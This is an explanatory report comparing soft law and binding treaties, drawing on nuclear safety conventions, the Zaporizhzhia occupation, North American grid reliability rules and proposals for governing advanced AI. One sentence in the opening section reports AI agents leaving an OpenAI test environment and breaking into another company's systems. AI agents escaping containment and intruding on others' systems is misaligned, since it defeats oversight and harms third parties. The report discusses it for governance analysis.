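# Soft law and binding international agreements for high-risk AI and critical infrastructure

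## What makes an international commitment binding

International commitments on dangerous technology take two forms. A binding agreement, usually a treaty, creates legal duties for the states that accept it, even if no one can enforce them. Soft law consists of written commitments, such as declarations, codes, norms and voluntary pledges, that guide conduct but create no legal duty. Governments have tried both for critical infrastructure (power, water, health, communications and other systems whose failure would endanger life or public order) and are now trying both for advanced artificial intelligence.

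The failures these agreements are meant to prevent spread well beyond where they start. Fallout from the 1986 Chernobyl reactor accident reached much of Europe, and the blackout of August 2003 hit both the United States and Canada. In July 2026, AI agents, programs that carry out multi-step tasks on their own, left a test environment at OpenAI and broke into another company's systems. Power systems and AI could also fail together. Baker (2024) warned in *International law and advanced AI* that a malfunction could have severe consequences as operators build AI into energy, financial and security networks. A ban on dangerous uses would not cover such malfunctions, because they can also occur in permitted uses.

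### From signature to legal duty

A treaty is a written agreement between states under international law. It can have any title, such as convention, protocol or covenant, as long as the states meant to bind themselves. The United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969) sets out the rules for making treaties and separates several steps that news reports often treat as one.

Negotiators adopt a text, and states' representatives then sign it. Signing can bind a state immediately if the treaty says so, but under most large treaties a state is bound only after it ratifies, the formal act that establishes its consent. Many governments need their legislature's approval before ratifying; an American president needs the approval of two thirds of the Senate. Until it ratifies, a signatory is not bound by the treaty's terms, but it must not do anything that would defeat the treaty's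 object and purpose unless it has made clear that it does not intend to join.

Even after a state ratifies a treaty, the treaty does not bind it until the treaty enters into force. The text normally sets the condition for this, often a certain number of ratifications. A conference adopted the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties in May 1969, but it did not enter into force until January 1980. A treaty in force binds only its parties, which must perform it in good faith and cannot use their domestic law as an excuse for failing to do so. When joining, a state may attach a reservation that excludes or changes a provision for that state alone, unless the treaty forbids the reservation or the reservation is incompatible with the treaty's purpose. A report that forty governments have "signed" an agreement therefore means little unless the reader also knows how many ratified it, with what reservations,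 and whether it is in force.

Even a binding treaty may not set up any body to enforce it or settle disputes. The 1963 treaty against nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water is legally binding and quite precise. But *The Concept of Legalization* (Abbott, Keohane and colleagues, 2000) pointed out that the treaty's parties delegated almost no legal authority. It provides no tribunal or inspectorate for a party that suspects another of cheating. Such gaps are common. *The Design of International Agreements* (Guzman, 2003) reported that only 20 of 100 treaties in a survey had provisions for settling disputes, and 12 of those were bilateral investment treaties, which protect foreign investors.

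A text with no legal force can still lead to penalties. The 1988 Basel Accord, on how much capital banks must hold against their loans, is not a treaty, so a state that ignored it broke no international law. But national regulators wrote its minimum ratios into their own rules and could penalize banks that fell short.

### Obligation, precision and delegation

Because legal form alone predicts so little, Abbott and colleagues described agreements on three scales. Obligation is the degree to which a rule legally binds the actors it addresses. Precision is how unambiguously it defines the conduct that it requires, permits or forbids. Delegation is how much authority the parties have given to third parties to interpret and apply the rules, to settle disputes and possibly to make more rules. An agreement can be high on one scale and low on another. These are some of their examples, in the rough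 high-or-low grading that they used:

| Instrument | Obligation | Precision | Delegation |
|---|---|---|---|
| World Trade Organization agreement on intellectual property | High | High | High |
| Original European competition rules | High | Low | High |
| Montreal Protocol on ozone-depleting substances (1987) | High | High | Low |
| Vienna Convention on the ozone layer (1985) | High | Low | Low |
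| Agenda 21, a UN environmental programme (1992) | Low | High | Moderate |
| Helsinki Final Act on security in Europe (1975) | Low | High | Low |

Of these examples, the competition rules are the most relevant to a new technology. They began as a few vague articles in a treaty, and European courts and officials, who had real authority to interpret them, developed them into a rich body of law. Treaty drafters and domestic lawmakers often handle uncertainty this way, by writing vague rules and delegating strong authority to interpret them.

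The 1985 ozone treaty was a framework convention, which sets general duties and institutions and leaves detailed rules to later protocols. Most of its commitments were little more than appeals to act. Two years later, the Montreal Protocol added precise, detailed rules. The parties later developed a procedure for handling non-compliance. It falls short of a court, but Abbott and colleagues judge that it appears to have had some effect on behaviour.

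Scholars disagree about where on these scales soft law begins. Kenneth Abbott and Duncan Snidal, who helped devise the scales, classify a commitment as soft law if it is weaker on any one of the three, and Shaffer and Pollack's *Hard vs. Soft Law* (2010) follows them. The 1985 ozone convention is soft law by that test, although it binds its parties. Guzman and Meyer's *International Soft Law* (2010) stays closer to the more common test of whether the text is legally binding. The common test makes cases easier to compare because a treaty can be called weak and still count as a treaty.

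None of the scales measures compliance. Abbott and colleagues deliberately left it out of their definition so that researchers could test whether harder law produces more of it. Compliance is also an unreliable measure of a rule's influence. Shaffer and Pollack quote the legal scholar Kal Raustiala, who separates compliance (conduct matches the rule) from effectiveness (the rule caused the conduct). A state that promises only what it was already doing will comply fully, even though the rule has not changed its conduct.

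### Why states choose one form or the other

The first reason Abbott and Snidal give for choosing soft law, as Shaffer and Pollack set out their argument, is that it is easier to agree on. Negotiators bargain harder and longer over words that will bind them, and agreement becomes more difficult when there are more parties or when they expect a fight over ratification at home. Baker notes that governments took more than ten years from the first UN discussions to negotiate the statute of the International Atomic Energy Agency. A government can usually accept a soft-law text without asking its legislature.

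Uncertainty is another reason to prefer soft law, because a government that does not know what rule it will want in five years has reason to avoid one that is hard to amend. A binding rule also limits sovereignty, particularly if it is subject to an outside court, because it takes decisions away from governments in the areas they guard most closely. Companies can also join soft law agreements. This matters for AI because corporate laboratories build the most powerful models, and a treaty would normally apply to them only through the domestic laws of the states that joined.

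The main argument for binding law is that it makes commitments more credible. Breaking a legal promise brings heavier consequences, through sanctions or damage to a state's reputation, so other states have more reason to rely on it. A legal commitment can also take effect inside a country, either directly in the courts or through a statute that the treaty requires, which gives citizens, firms and opposition parties a way to challenge a government that backslides. Dispute settlement provides a way to decide what an unclear clause means and whether a state has broken it. Abbott and Snidal therefore expect states to prefer hard law where cooperation brings large gains and cheating is tempting and harmful to the others. Soft law is weakest under the same conditions. Pasqua, in *Bridging Soft and Hard Law in AI Governance*, observes that voluntary AI guidelines depend on reputation, public scrutiny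 and companies' internal governance, and that firms or states might ignore them under strong commercial or political pressure.

Governments often choose a weaker form of agreement than they could, although this reasoning suggests they should nearly always want the strongest, as businesses do when they write contracts. Guzman attributes the difference to who receives the penalty. A firm that breaks a contract pays damages, so the other firm gains what the first one loses. A state that breaks a treaty loses reputation or suffers retaliation, and its victim gets little or nothing back. Stronger enforcement therefore helps both sides if it persuades a state to comply, but increases their joint loss if the state breaks its promise anyway. Governments that think such a breach is likely enough will choose the weaker text, even though they would all prefer compliance.

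The explanation works well for trade or banking, where the parties can tolerate an occasional breach. It is weaker where a single breach could do irreparable harm, because deterring that breach would justify considerable joint loss.

### A rule for compliance

A simple formula captures the incentives. An actor that looks only to its own interest keeps a commitment when

$$c \le p \times s + r$$

Here $c$ is what the actor loses by complying, including whatever it could have gained by cheating, $p$ is the chance that others detect a breach, $s$ is the sanction that follows detection, and $r$ is the loss of reputation. Sanctions and reputational loss come from Guzman's account of why states comply, which this formula simplifies.

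Suppose that $c$ is 10, $p$ is 0.2, $s$ is 20 and $r$ is 3. The right-hand side is 0.2 × 20 + 3 = 7, which is less than 10, so the actor defects. If better monitoring raises the chance of detection to 0.5, the right-hand side becomes 13 and the actor complies under the same sanction. The right-hand side reaches 10 when the chance of detection is 0.35 or, with detection still at 0.2, when the sanction is 35. Under a pledge with no sanction, reputation alone would have to be worth 10.

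Legal form matters only through its effect on the terms in the formula. Making a promise a treaty may raise $s$ and $r$, and inspections raise $p$. A voluntary scheme with good inspectors can therefore work better than a treaty with no inspectors.

A sanction does not need a court either. President Carter signed the SALT II treaty on strategic nuclear arms in 1979 but gave up on ratification after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, and the Reagan administration told Moscow that it would not ratify the treaty either. Reagan nonetheless announced that the United States would respect the limits as long as the Soviet Union did. Guzman and Meyer recount that both sides applied them on that basis for several years. Each side's threat to stop complying if the other did kept the arrangement going.

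The formula counts the loss of reputation as certain, but outsiders cannot think worse of a state for a breach they never hear about. If $r$ also depends on detection, the second example gives 0.5 × 23 = 11.5, which is still enough, but the tipping point rises from 0.35 to about 0.43. The formula also treats a state as a single, lasting decision-maker, though the minister who gains from a breach may leave office before the country's reputation suffers. Sanctions also harm the states that impose them, so each injured state has a reason to wait for another to act. Raising the penalty will not enable a government to comply if it lacks the money or the engineers.

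A deeper objection is that the formula treats $c$ as fixed. Constructivist scholars, who study how dealings between states change what those states want, argue that discussion and persuasion can lower $c$. If they are right, soft law may work in a way that counting penalties would miss. Nobody can measure the formula's terms with much confidence, so it is most useful for asking which of them a proposed agreement would change.

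### Coordination problems and races

In a pure coordination problem, $c$ is zero or below once everyone expects the others to follow the rule. Drivers keep to the left where everyone else does, and would do so even without police. Guzman and Meyer argue that any method of choosing a common rule will produce compliance here, and that soft law may be the sensible choice because it can be easier to make. Many technical standards work this way.

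A race between countries is usually a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing ahead whatever the other does, yet both would be better off if both held back. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a collection of game-theory scenarios about AI safety risks, classes races for AI capability as prisoner's dilemmas and standard-setting as a coordination problem. In one scenario, a defence minister is negotiating with a rival country over autonomous strike drones. A strict, verifiable limit would preserve rough parity and reduce the chance of accidental escalation, but the minister does best by accelerating while the rival keeps to the limit.

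Some arms races are easier to restrain than a prisoner's dilemma. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) notes that in 1978 the political scientist Robert Jervis also analysed rivalry between states as a stag hunt, a game in which a state prefers restraint as long as it expects restraint from the others. The obstacle is then mistrust, and reassurance may be enough where a prisoner's dilemma would require punishment. Rival governments may not know which game they are in, so an agreement with inspections is safer, because inspections reassure states that comply and also expose violations.

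*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) examines what an agreement to pause frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models of the day, would require during a race. In its model, a leading and a following country both gain from a mutual pause, but each is tempted to advance in secret. The pause can hold if the monitoring needed to deter cheating costs no more than either country gains from cooperating. But computing power keeps accumulating during the pause, so the longer it lasts, the faster a secret programme could reach the frozen frontier and the less time the other country would have to respond.

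In Gan's main example, the follower would need 12 months to catch up at the start of the pause and 5.74 months after two years. Cooperation is sustainable until month 18.9. Halving the cost of monitoring extends this to month 31.8, and doubling it makes cooperation unsustainable from the first day. The inputs are assumptions, so these dates are not forecasts. The mechanism is more useful because it adds timing to the compliance rule. A sanction deters only if the injured side can apply it before the cheating side has won.

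Monitoring costs money and can also expose secrets. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) treats verification and enforcement as central to reducing the chance that rivals defect. Inspectors would need to confirm compliance while learning as little else as possible, and the paper describes how to do this as an open research problem. Gan's model counts the resources that monitoring uses but not the security risks of openness, so real governments would probably find a pause harder to accept than the example suggests.

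### The duty that needs no new treaty

States also have duties under customary international law, even without signing a treaty. Its rules grow out of what states generally do in the belief that the law requires it. One rule obliges a state to prevent activities under its control from causing significant harm across its borders. In a classic case, an arbitral tribunal in 1941 held Canada responsible for fumes from a smelter at Trail, British Columbia, that had damaged farmland in Washington State.

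The International Court of Justice, the UN's main court, applied the duty to climate change in a unanimous advisory opinion of 23 July 2025. States must prevent significant damage to the environment and cooperate in good faith, according to the summary in *Climate*, a notice from the United Nations information centre UNRIC. The court rejected some governments' argument that the climate treaties displaced customary international law. *The ICJ and the climate crisis*, a commentary by the law firm A&O Shearman, stresses that the duty therefore applies to all states, including those outside the treaties.

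The duty requires due diligence, a standard of effort that the court called stringent in the case of the climate. A state must use all the means reasonably available to it, and what is reasonable depends on its circumstances and on the risk. Harm can therefore still occur even if a state meets the standard.

This duty easily covers a reactor accident but fits cascading blackouts and runaway software less well, because the court was dealing with environmental harm and a lawyer would have to argue by analogy. No court has settled how much disruption to a neighbour's grid counts as "significant", or which precautions a government reasonably owes against an AI agent that escapes from a laboratory. An advisory opinion is not itself binding, and no inspectorate checks compliance with the duty. On the three scales, the duty is high in obligation and low in precision and delegation, roughly like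 the 1985 ozone convention.

Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025) argue in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* that existing law already obliges states to regulate AI against the risk of human extinction. Their first premise is that the precautionary principle is a general principle of international law. Under that principle, a lack of full scientific certainty does not justify delay when the harm could be irreversible. Their second premise is that the right to life in human rights law requires states to protect life actively. The first premise is easier to attack, and Druzin and colleagues acknowledge that lawyers still debate the principle's exact contours.

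If a court accepted the whole argument, a government would know that it had to regulate AI, but not which models, above what threshold or with what tests. Non-binding standards could supply some of that detail. Guzman and Meyer count this among the functions of soft law, which shapes what states expect a binding rule to require. A voluntary safety standard may therefore become the measure of whether a government took reasonable care.

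## Nuclear safety treaties after Chernobyl and Fukushima

A reactor at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, exploded on 26 April 1986. The Soviet government did not announce the accident until the evening of 28 April, after workers at a Swedish power station had detected the fallout. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) promotes peaceful nuclear technology and checks that states do not divert it to weapons. Five months after the accident, its member states adopted two treaties, one on warning other countries about a nuclear accident and the other on helping the country where it happens.

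### The two treaties of 1986

The notification treaty covers accidents at any reactor, or in the handling of fuel, waste and other radioactive material, if a release could cross a border and affect another state's safety. The *1986 Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* (Centre for International Law, 1986) requires the state concerned to notify the IAEA and any country that may be affected "forthwith", giving the nature, time and place of the accident. That state must then "promptly" supply what it knows about the cause, the release, the weather and its own protective measures, and keep this information up to date.

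The treaty sets no deadline in hours and no penalty. The state that had the accident is also the first to judge whether the release could matter abroad. If two parties cannot settle a dispute within a year, either can take it to arbitration or the International Court of Justice, but a state may opt out of both when it joins.

The *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* needed the consent of only three states to take effect. Czechoslovakia, Denmark and Norway bound themselves by signature on the day it opened, according to the United Nations Treaty Series (1986), and it entered into force on 27 October 1986 (IAEA, 1986).

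Under the IAEA's *Convention on Assistance in the Case of a Nuclear Accident* (1986), a state that needs help may ask any other party or the IAEA. A party that receives a request must promptly decide whether it can help and on what terms, and reply, but it does not have to help. Parties also tell the IAEA, within the limits of their capabilities, which experts and equipment they could lend.

Governments could agree on these treaties quickly because neither requires much that a state would want to refuse in an emergency. Admitting an accident is embarrassing, but radiation monitors in other countries make a large one hard to hide, even without inspectors. Neither treaty obliges a state to run its reactors safely.

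### Duties and peer review under the 1994 Convention

The Convention on Nuclear Safety, adopted in June 1994, does impose that obligation, but only for land-based civil nuclear power plants. It needed 22 ratifications to take effect, including 17 from states with at least one reactor that had operated, so countries without nuclear power could not bring it into force by themselves. It entered into force in October 1996.

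The IAEA's *Introduction to the CNS and Its Associated Rules of Procedure and Guidelines* (2024) reprints the main duties under the Convention on Nuclear Safety. Each party must license and inspect its plants and be able to suspend or revoke a licence. It must have a regulator with adequate authority, money and staff, effectively separate from any body that promotes nuclear energy. It must ensure that safety assessments take place before construction and throughout a plant's life. It must also ensure that operators and authorities test their emergency plans, and that neighbouring countries receive the information they need to make their own plans.

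Most of these are duties to take "the appropriate steps", and the preamble commits the parties to fundamental principles rather than detailed standards. The article on older plants leaves states particularly wide discretion. A state must urgently make all reasonably practicable improvements to plants that existed when it joined. If it cannot upgrade a plant, it "should" plan to shut it down as soon as practically possible, but it may consider energy supply and social and economic effects when deciding the timing. A government that needed the electricity could keep a substandard reactor running for years without clearly breaching this article.

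The parties check each other through peer review, a procedure in which states examine and question each other's reports without power to punish. It normally runs on a three-year cycle:

1. About 19 months before a review meeting, the parties elect officers and divide into country groups. No officer serves in a group that includes his or her own country.
2. Each party submits a national report seven and a half months before the meeting, explaining how it has carried out each obligation.
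3. Other parties send written questions up to four months before the meeting, and answers are due one month before it.
4. At the meeting, in Vienna, each country presents its report and takes more questions. Its group then agrees on a review that lists good practices and "challenges", meaning problems that need further work.
5. The full meeting hears the groups' findings and adopts a public summary by consensus.

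The debates are confidential, and the consensus rule lets a party block criticism of itself in the summary. There are no sanctions, but a country that has made no progress on a challenge can expect the issue to be raised again at the next meeting.

Eighty-seven of the 98 parties attended the tenth review meeting in April 2026, according to the IAEA's *Summary Report* (2026). Thirteen parties submitted no national report, 11 more submitted theirs late, and 33 asked no written questions. Parties answered 5,246 of the 5,481 questions on time. None of the 13 operates a nuclear power plant, which makes their missing reports less serious. It is more worrying that China submitted its report late and that Bangladesh, which was building its first plant, did not respond to its questions.

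The groups identified 164 challenges and 57 suggestions. Switzerland's nuclear regulator, ENSI (2026), reported that the only challenge identified for Switzerland concerned the long-term availability of technical expertise. Such a finding may help a regulator argue for staff and money, but it does not certify that a reactor is safe.

### The IAEA's powers and its non-binding standards

Under the Convention, the IAEA convenes and supports the meetings. It has no authority to order a repair or close a reactor, and its safety review teams visit plants and regulators only when a government invites them. The agency's safeguards inspectors have rights of access under separate agreements, but they check whether nuclear material is being diverted to weapons, not whether there are safety faults. Proposals for an "IAEA for AI", such as Völkerrechtsblog's *Should AI Be Organized?* (2026), draw on those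 safeguards powers.

The IAEA also writes safety standards in three tiers: a short set of fundamental principles, requirements that use "shall", and guides that use "should". The standards bind the IAEA in its own operations and bind states in projects the IAEA assists. Otherwise, governments decide whether to adopt them.

The IAEA's non-binding safety documents have had a wide influence on binding law, though it is difficult to measure. Negotiators took much of the 1994 Convention from principles that the IAEA had published in 1993. According to the GAO's *Nuclear Safety* (2010), a study by the US Congress's audit office, the European Union also relied partly on IAEA documents for a 2009 nuclear safety directive, which its members had to write into national law.

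A separate code of conduct, which the IAEA's board approved in 2003, covers the radioactive sources that hospitals and industry use. In 1987, four people died after scavengers in Goiânia, Brazil, broke open an abandoned radiotherapy source. Governments write to the IAEA's director general to say that they support the code and are working towards following it, but they do not ratify it.

More than 140 states have made that commitment, compared with 98 parties to the Convention. This is partly because nearly every country has radioactive sources, while only 37 of the Convention's parties have nuclear power plants in operation, under construction or permanently shut down. A country can also support the code without keeping a reliable register of its sources or tracking those that go missing.

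### Whether peer review changed practice

Some of the most direct evidence on whether the Convention improved safety comes from a GAO survey of 64 parties. The 32 that replied operated 404 of the world's 437 power reactors. Nearly all 32 called the Convention very or somewhat useful for strengthening safety at home and worldwide.

Interviews produced more specific examples. Representatives of China and Pakistan said the Convention had influenced their countries to make their regulators more independent and effective. Russia and Finland were developing a system to improve communication between their plant operators after their officials met at review meetings. Questions about the American report in 2008 led the United States to agree to discuss stricter radiation-exposure standards with state governments and plant operators, though not to adopt them.

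Half of the parties that replied to the survey said the lack of performance metrics limited the Convention's usefulness. Without common measures, readers may be unable to tell from two successive national reports whether safety has improved. One weakness of the survey is that it asked officials to judge a process they took part in.

Japan is the clearest case in which peer review under the Convention on Nuclear Safety failed to secure an independent regulator. The Convention requires a regulator to be effectively separate from the promoters of nuclear power, and Japan was among the 45 parties that the IAEA listed at the first review meeting in 1999. But from 2001, Japan's main nuclear safety regulator was part of the ministry that promoted nuclear power. Despite years of reviews, Japan created an independent regulator only in 2012, after an earthquake and tsunami had caused three meltdowns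 at the Fukushima Daiichi plant in March 2011. Peer review probably helps most when a government already wants a stronger regulator and can use foreign criticism to support the case at home.

The GAO found that 26 of 60 parties posted their 2008 national reports on the IAEA's public website, down from 30 in 2005. The parties later made the process more open. Since the 2017 review, the IAEA has published each report within 90 days of the meeting unless the country concerned objects. The parties were able to make this change by revising their guidelines, without sending an amendment to any parliament.

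### Switzerland's amendment and the Vienna Declaration

After Fukushima forced more than 160,000 people from their homes, Switzerland responded in December 2013 by proposing to add a paragraph to the treaty's article on design and construction. Nuclear plants would have to be designed to prevent accidents and, if one happened, to avoid releases that cause long-term contamination outside the site. The more contentious sentence applied these objectives to existing plants too, to identify and carry out "appropriate safety improvements".

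In April 2014 a two-thirds majority voted to hold a diplomatic conference on the proposed amendment. A working group under Rafael Grossi, then Argentina's ambassador in Vienna and now the IAEA's director general, spent seven months on it and concluded that consensus was impossible. Diplomats told Nasralla (2015, *U.S. derails amendment to toughen nuclear safety pact*) that the United States and Russia opposed the amendment.

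Opponents argued that national parliaments would take years to ratify a change meant to improve safety quickly, and that some might never do so. They also said tougher terms could put off countries already reluctant to submit fully to peer review. A senior American official argued that ratification would distract parties from the effort to secure full participation. Hans Wanner, the head of ENSI, listed the cost of refitting old plants among the reasons for opposition, and ENSI's *International community adopts Swiss idea for improving nuclear power plant safety* adds that some governments found the technical meaning of the duty to upgrade plants unclear.

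Russia publicly emphasised unity. In Berdennikov (2015), *Remarks by Ambassador-at-Large Grigory Berdennikov*, the head of its delegation welcomed the fact that the conference had preserved the Convention's "integrity" and avoided a split among the parties.

The conference instead adopted the Vienna Declaration on Nuclear Safety by consensus on 9 February 2015. The full text, in the IAEA's *Summary Report* (2015), contains principles to guide the parties "as appropriate". Its objective for new plants is close to the Swiss one, and it calls for regular safety assessments of existing plants throughout their lives. Operators should then make reasonably practicable or achievable improvements in a timely manner. National rules should take account of the IAEA's standards.

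The Declaration is not legally binding, but the parties agreed to cover its principles in the national reports that the Convention already legally required them to submit, starting with the next review. A government therefore has to explain its approach to the other parties, even though the Declaration creates no legal duty to upgrade a plant.

The European Union had already made a similar objective binding on its members in a directive of July 2014, which they had until August 2017 to write into national law. If a government fails to comply, the European Commission can take it to the EU's Court of Justice, which can ultimately impose fines.

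| | Swiss amendment | Vienna Declaration | EU directive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal force | Treaty duty for states that ratified it | Political commitment | Binding on EU members |
| New plants | Avoid releases that cause long-term contamination off site | Mitigate such releases; avoid early releases and those large enough to require long-term protection | Avoid early releases and large releases |
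| Existing plants | Apply the same objectives to find and make improvements | Assess regularly and make reasonably practicable or achievable improvements | Use the objective as a reference for reasonably practicable improvements |
| Consequence of failure | Questions from other parties | Questions from other parties | Court action and possible fines |

Wanner pointed out that the Declaration was more specific than the amendment in some respects, particularly on early and large releases and on regular assessments. Governments accepted more precise wording once it no longer bound them, so the disagreement was at least partly about legal form, although the Declaration's softer wording on existing plants also removed some of the cost.

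The EU's rule is also less strict than its enforcement mechanisms suggest. The objective applies in full only to plants that received their first construction licence after 14 August 2014, and nearly every reactor operating in the EU is older. For these older plants, a court would have to decide which improvements were reasonably practicable, and it would probably give national regulators considerable latitude on that question.

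The Declaration's effect is harder to establish. In their 2026 summary, the parties concluded that national reports confirmed "continued alignment" with the principles. The governments that wrote those reports also approved the summary. It does not list the plants that operators upgraded or the improvements that regulators rejected as impracticable.

### Is the Convention toothless?

The Convention has no sanctions, which is why critics call it toothless. Its defenders reply that stricter terms would have kept out the countries that mattered most. According to the GAO, officials said the treaty was meant to attract as many members as possible, especially countries in Eastern Europe and the former Soviet Union with potentially unsafe reactors. A stricter treaty without those countries would have done little about the reactors that most worried their neighbours. By 2010 every country that operated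 a civilian power reactor was a party. Iran, which has since started its reactor at Bushehr, was still not a party in April 2026.

Wanner similarly argued that the amendment would have won votes from countries without nuclear plants and from countries, such as France and Switzerland, whose laws already contained its requirements. But the United States, China and India could have declined to ratify it, which would have exempted a large share of the world's reactors. Wanner's testimony is persuasive because Switzerland had lobbied hard for the binding version.

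But those countries would have remained in the Convention even if they had failed to ratify the amendment. An amendment binds only the parties that ratify it, and this one needed ratification by three quarters of all parties, then 58 of 77, to take effect. The United States could have rejected the new paragraph and remained subject to the 1994 duties and peer review. The amendment would probably have either failed to take effect or created the two-tier system that Grossi told the conference would be "a clear loss". Europe already had stricter rules of its own, and the countries bound by them continued to take part in the Convention's reviews.

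The defence is therefore stronger for the original Convention than for the decision to abandon the amendment. It also does not explain why the parties left other gaps. They could adopt common performance measures, or agree to invite IAEA safety missions at fixed intervals, without creating sanctions. Either step would make poor performance easier to detect, and so more damaging to the reputation of governments that tolerate it. Some governments might resist the exposure, but they would have little basis for objecting that their parliaments would refuse to ratify penalties.

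### Zaporizhzhia and the limits of law in war

The Convention assumes that a state controls its own nuclear plants. Russian forces seized Ukraine's Zaporizhzhia plant, the largest in Europe, in the first weeks of the full-scale invasion in 2022. All six reactors are now in cold shutdown, but their fuel still needs cooling, and the pumps need electricity.

Article 56 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, a binding 1977 treaty to which both Russia and Ukraine are parties, prohibits attacks on nuclear power stations, even when they are military objectives, if an attack could release dangerous forces and cause severe civilian losses. The protection lapses only if a station supplies power in regular, significant and direct support of military operations and an attack is the only feasible way to end that support, so the exception does not apply to a plant that generates no electricity.

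The article does not prohibit an army from occupying a plant, and the parties need only try to avoid placing military objectives nearby. It protects military objectives in the vicinity if attacking them could cause a release, but it is less clear whether it covers a transmission line many kilometres away. The general rules that protect civilians and civilian property still apply there.

In May 2023 Grossi set out five principles for Zaporizhzhia at the UN Security Council. No one should attack the plant or launch an attack from it, and no one should use it as a base for heavy weapons or for troops who could attack from it. Off-site power should remain available and secure, all essential safety systems should be protected from attack and sabotage, and no one should take any action that undermines these principles. The principles address the plant's vulnerabilities, particularly its power supply,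 more specifically than Article 56 does, but they are not a treaty and carry no penalty.

Neither the treaty nor the principles have kept the plant out of the fighting. Each side routinely accuses the other of endangering it, as Reuters' *IAEA working with Russia, Ukraine on ceasefire to repair power link* (2026) notes. In early November 2026 Grossi called for an immediate end to attacks on the plant's staff, according to Vedomosti's *Гросси* (2026). On 25 November the plant lost its only remaining external power line, reportedly because of military activity. World Nuclear News' *IAEA seeks fresh local ceasefire for Zaporizhzhia power line repairs* (2026) reported that the plant needed its emergency diesel generators for the 28th time since the war began. The staff stopped heating the site to save fuel and ran the cooling pumps only part of the time. The IAEA estimated that the remaining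 diesel would last more than ten days.

The occupation has also disrupted peer review. At the April 2026 meeting, Russia tried to report on Zaporizhzhia as a plant under its own jurisdiction. The *UK statement to the 10th Review Meeting* (2026) rejected this, arguing that only Ukraine may report on the plant and that the occupation prevents the Ukrainian regulator and operator from doing their jobs. The meeting's summary states that one party, which it does not name, could only partly meet its obligations because it had lost control of a plant in an armed conflict. The summary mentions Zaporizhzhia only in a footnote about the parties' disagreement.

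The IAEA has been most useful in practical work that requires both sides' consent. Since 2022 it has stationed experts at Ukrainian nuclear plants, which gives other governments a source of information besides the warring parties. But these experts can report a severed power line more easily than they can prove who cut it, and the agency cannot punish either side. In late November it was trying to arrange a ninth local ceasefire so that crews could repair the line. It was also seeking a separate agreement to restore a second, higher-voltage connection, because without it the next break would leave the plant relying on diesel generators again.

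## Electricity grid standards: from voluntary to mandatory

Power companies in North America ran their shared grid under voluntary reliability rules for almost forty years. In 2007 the United States made the rules mandatory, with fines for breaking them. The same organisation wrote them before and after the change, so the grid allows a more direct comparison of soft and binding rules than the nuclear conventions do. However, the binding rules are domestic law and apply to companies rather than states.

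### The blackout of 14 August 2003

The electricity industry founded NERC, now the North American Electric Reliability Corporation, in 1968, three years after a blackout cut power to about 30 million people in the United States and Canada. Its members drafted operating policies and voted on them. A central rule required operators to run the grid so that it could survive the sudden loss of any one line or generator, and to restore that ability within 30 minutes of losing one. Regional councils audited the operators, but operators did not have to fix the problems the audits found, and NERC could not fine anyone.

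The 2003 blackout began at FirstEnergy, a utility in northern Ohio. Its control-room computers started to fail at 14:14, and its operators did not realise their alarms had stopped working. Between 15:05 and 15:41, three of its 345-kilovolt lines failed after touching trees that the company had allowed to grow too tall. Each loss pushed more power onto the remaining lines. The local lower-voltage network began to collapse, and at 16:05:57 another major line shut down. After that the failure spread too fast for operators to stop. Protective devices disconnected overloaded lines and generators from Michigan to New York and Ontario, and by 16:12 the Northeast had split into separate electrical islands.

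The blackout affected about 50 million people and 61,800 megawatts of demand in eight states and Ontario, according to the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004). Some parts of the United States had no power for four days, and Ontario had rolling blackouts for more than a week. Estimates of the cost to the United States ranged from $4 billion to $10 billion.

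NERC identified seven violations of its policies. FirstEnergy committed four of them. It did not return its system to a safe state within 30 minutes, warn its neighbours or use its analysis tools, and its monitoring equipment was inadequate. The other three involved MISO and PJM, which oversee the grid across several states. MISO used out-of-date data and did not alert other coordinators, and the two organisations had no joint procedure for handling problems near their shared boundary.

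The task force's leading recommendation was to make compliance mandatory, with substantial penalties. It judged that clear, mandatory standards "might have averted the start of this blackout". Making the standards clear mattered as much as making them mandatory. NERC's policies did not define requirements for keeping trees away from lines, although trees caused all three early line failures. They also lacked detailed requirements for testing the monitoring systems that failed. Some voltage rules were so ambiguous that FirstEnergy could interpret them as allowing inadequate practices. If Congress had only attached fines to the 2003 rules, FirstEnergy could still have argued that it had broken no rule about trees.

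### The 2005 statute and its penalties

The Energy Policy Act of 2005 added section 215 to the Federal Power Act. The section requires the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) to certify one organisation to develop and enforce reliability standards. FERC chose NERC in 2006, and the first 83 standards became mandatory in June 2007.

The industry still drafts the standards and votes on them, and FERC then approves them or sends them back. FERC can order NERC to propose a standard on a particular subject by a deadline, as its *Reliability Standard(s) Pertaining to Computational Load Integration* (2026) sets out, but it does not write the standard. The statute therefore raised obligation and delegation at once, while precision had to improve one standard at a time. One of the early mandatory standards dealt with trees near high-voltage lines.

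NERC and six regional organisations audit the companies on NERC's register and investigate major failures. Companies also report many of their own breaches, and must submit plans to correct them. Inflation adjustments have raised the maximum fine from $1 million per violation per day to more than $1.5 million.

Florida Power & Light paid the best-known early penalty. In February 2008 one of its engineers, working on a faulty switch at a substation near Miami, disabled both the main and the backup protection, which should have isolated the short circuit that followed. The disturbance took out 22 transmission lines and about 4,300 MW of generation, and nearly a million customers lost power. The company settled for $25 million in October 2009. It paid $10 million to the US Treasury and $10 million to NERC, and had to spend the other $5 million on improving reliability.

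A fine of $25 million equals the maximum penalty at the time for a single violation lasting 25 days. Regulators could hardly miss this breach because it blacked out much of southern Florida, but most breaches cause no outage. If a company expected the same fine but only a one in five chance that auditors would notice, its expected penalty would be $5 million (0.2 × $25 million). A company looking only at the fine might then decide not to spend $6 million on compliance. Routine audits can raise the chance of detecting a breach before anything has gone wrong.

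### Shared standards without a treaty

Canadian and American operators share transmission lines, but NERC cannot use section 215 to fine a utility in Canada. The 2005 statute urged the president to negotiate international agreements on compliance with Canada and Mexico. Canada and the United States still have no treaty on the standards. Instead, NERC writes common standards, and Canadian provinces, which regulate most of the country's electricity, make them binding under their own laws.

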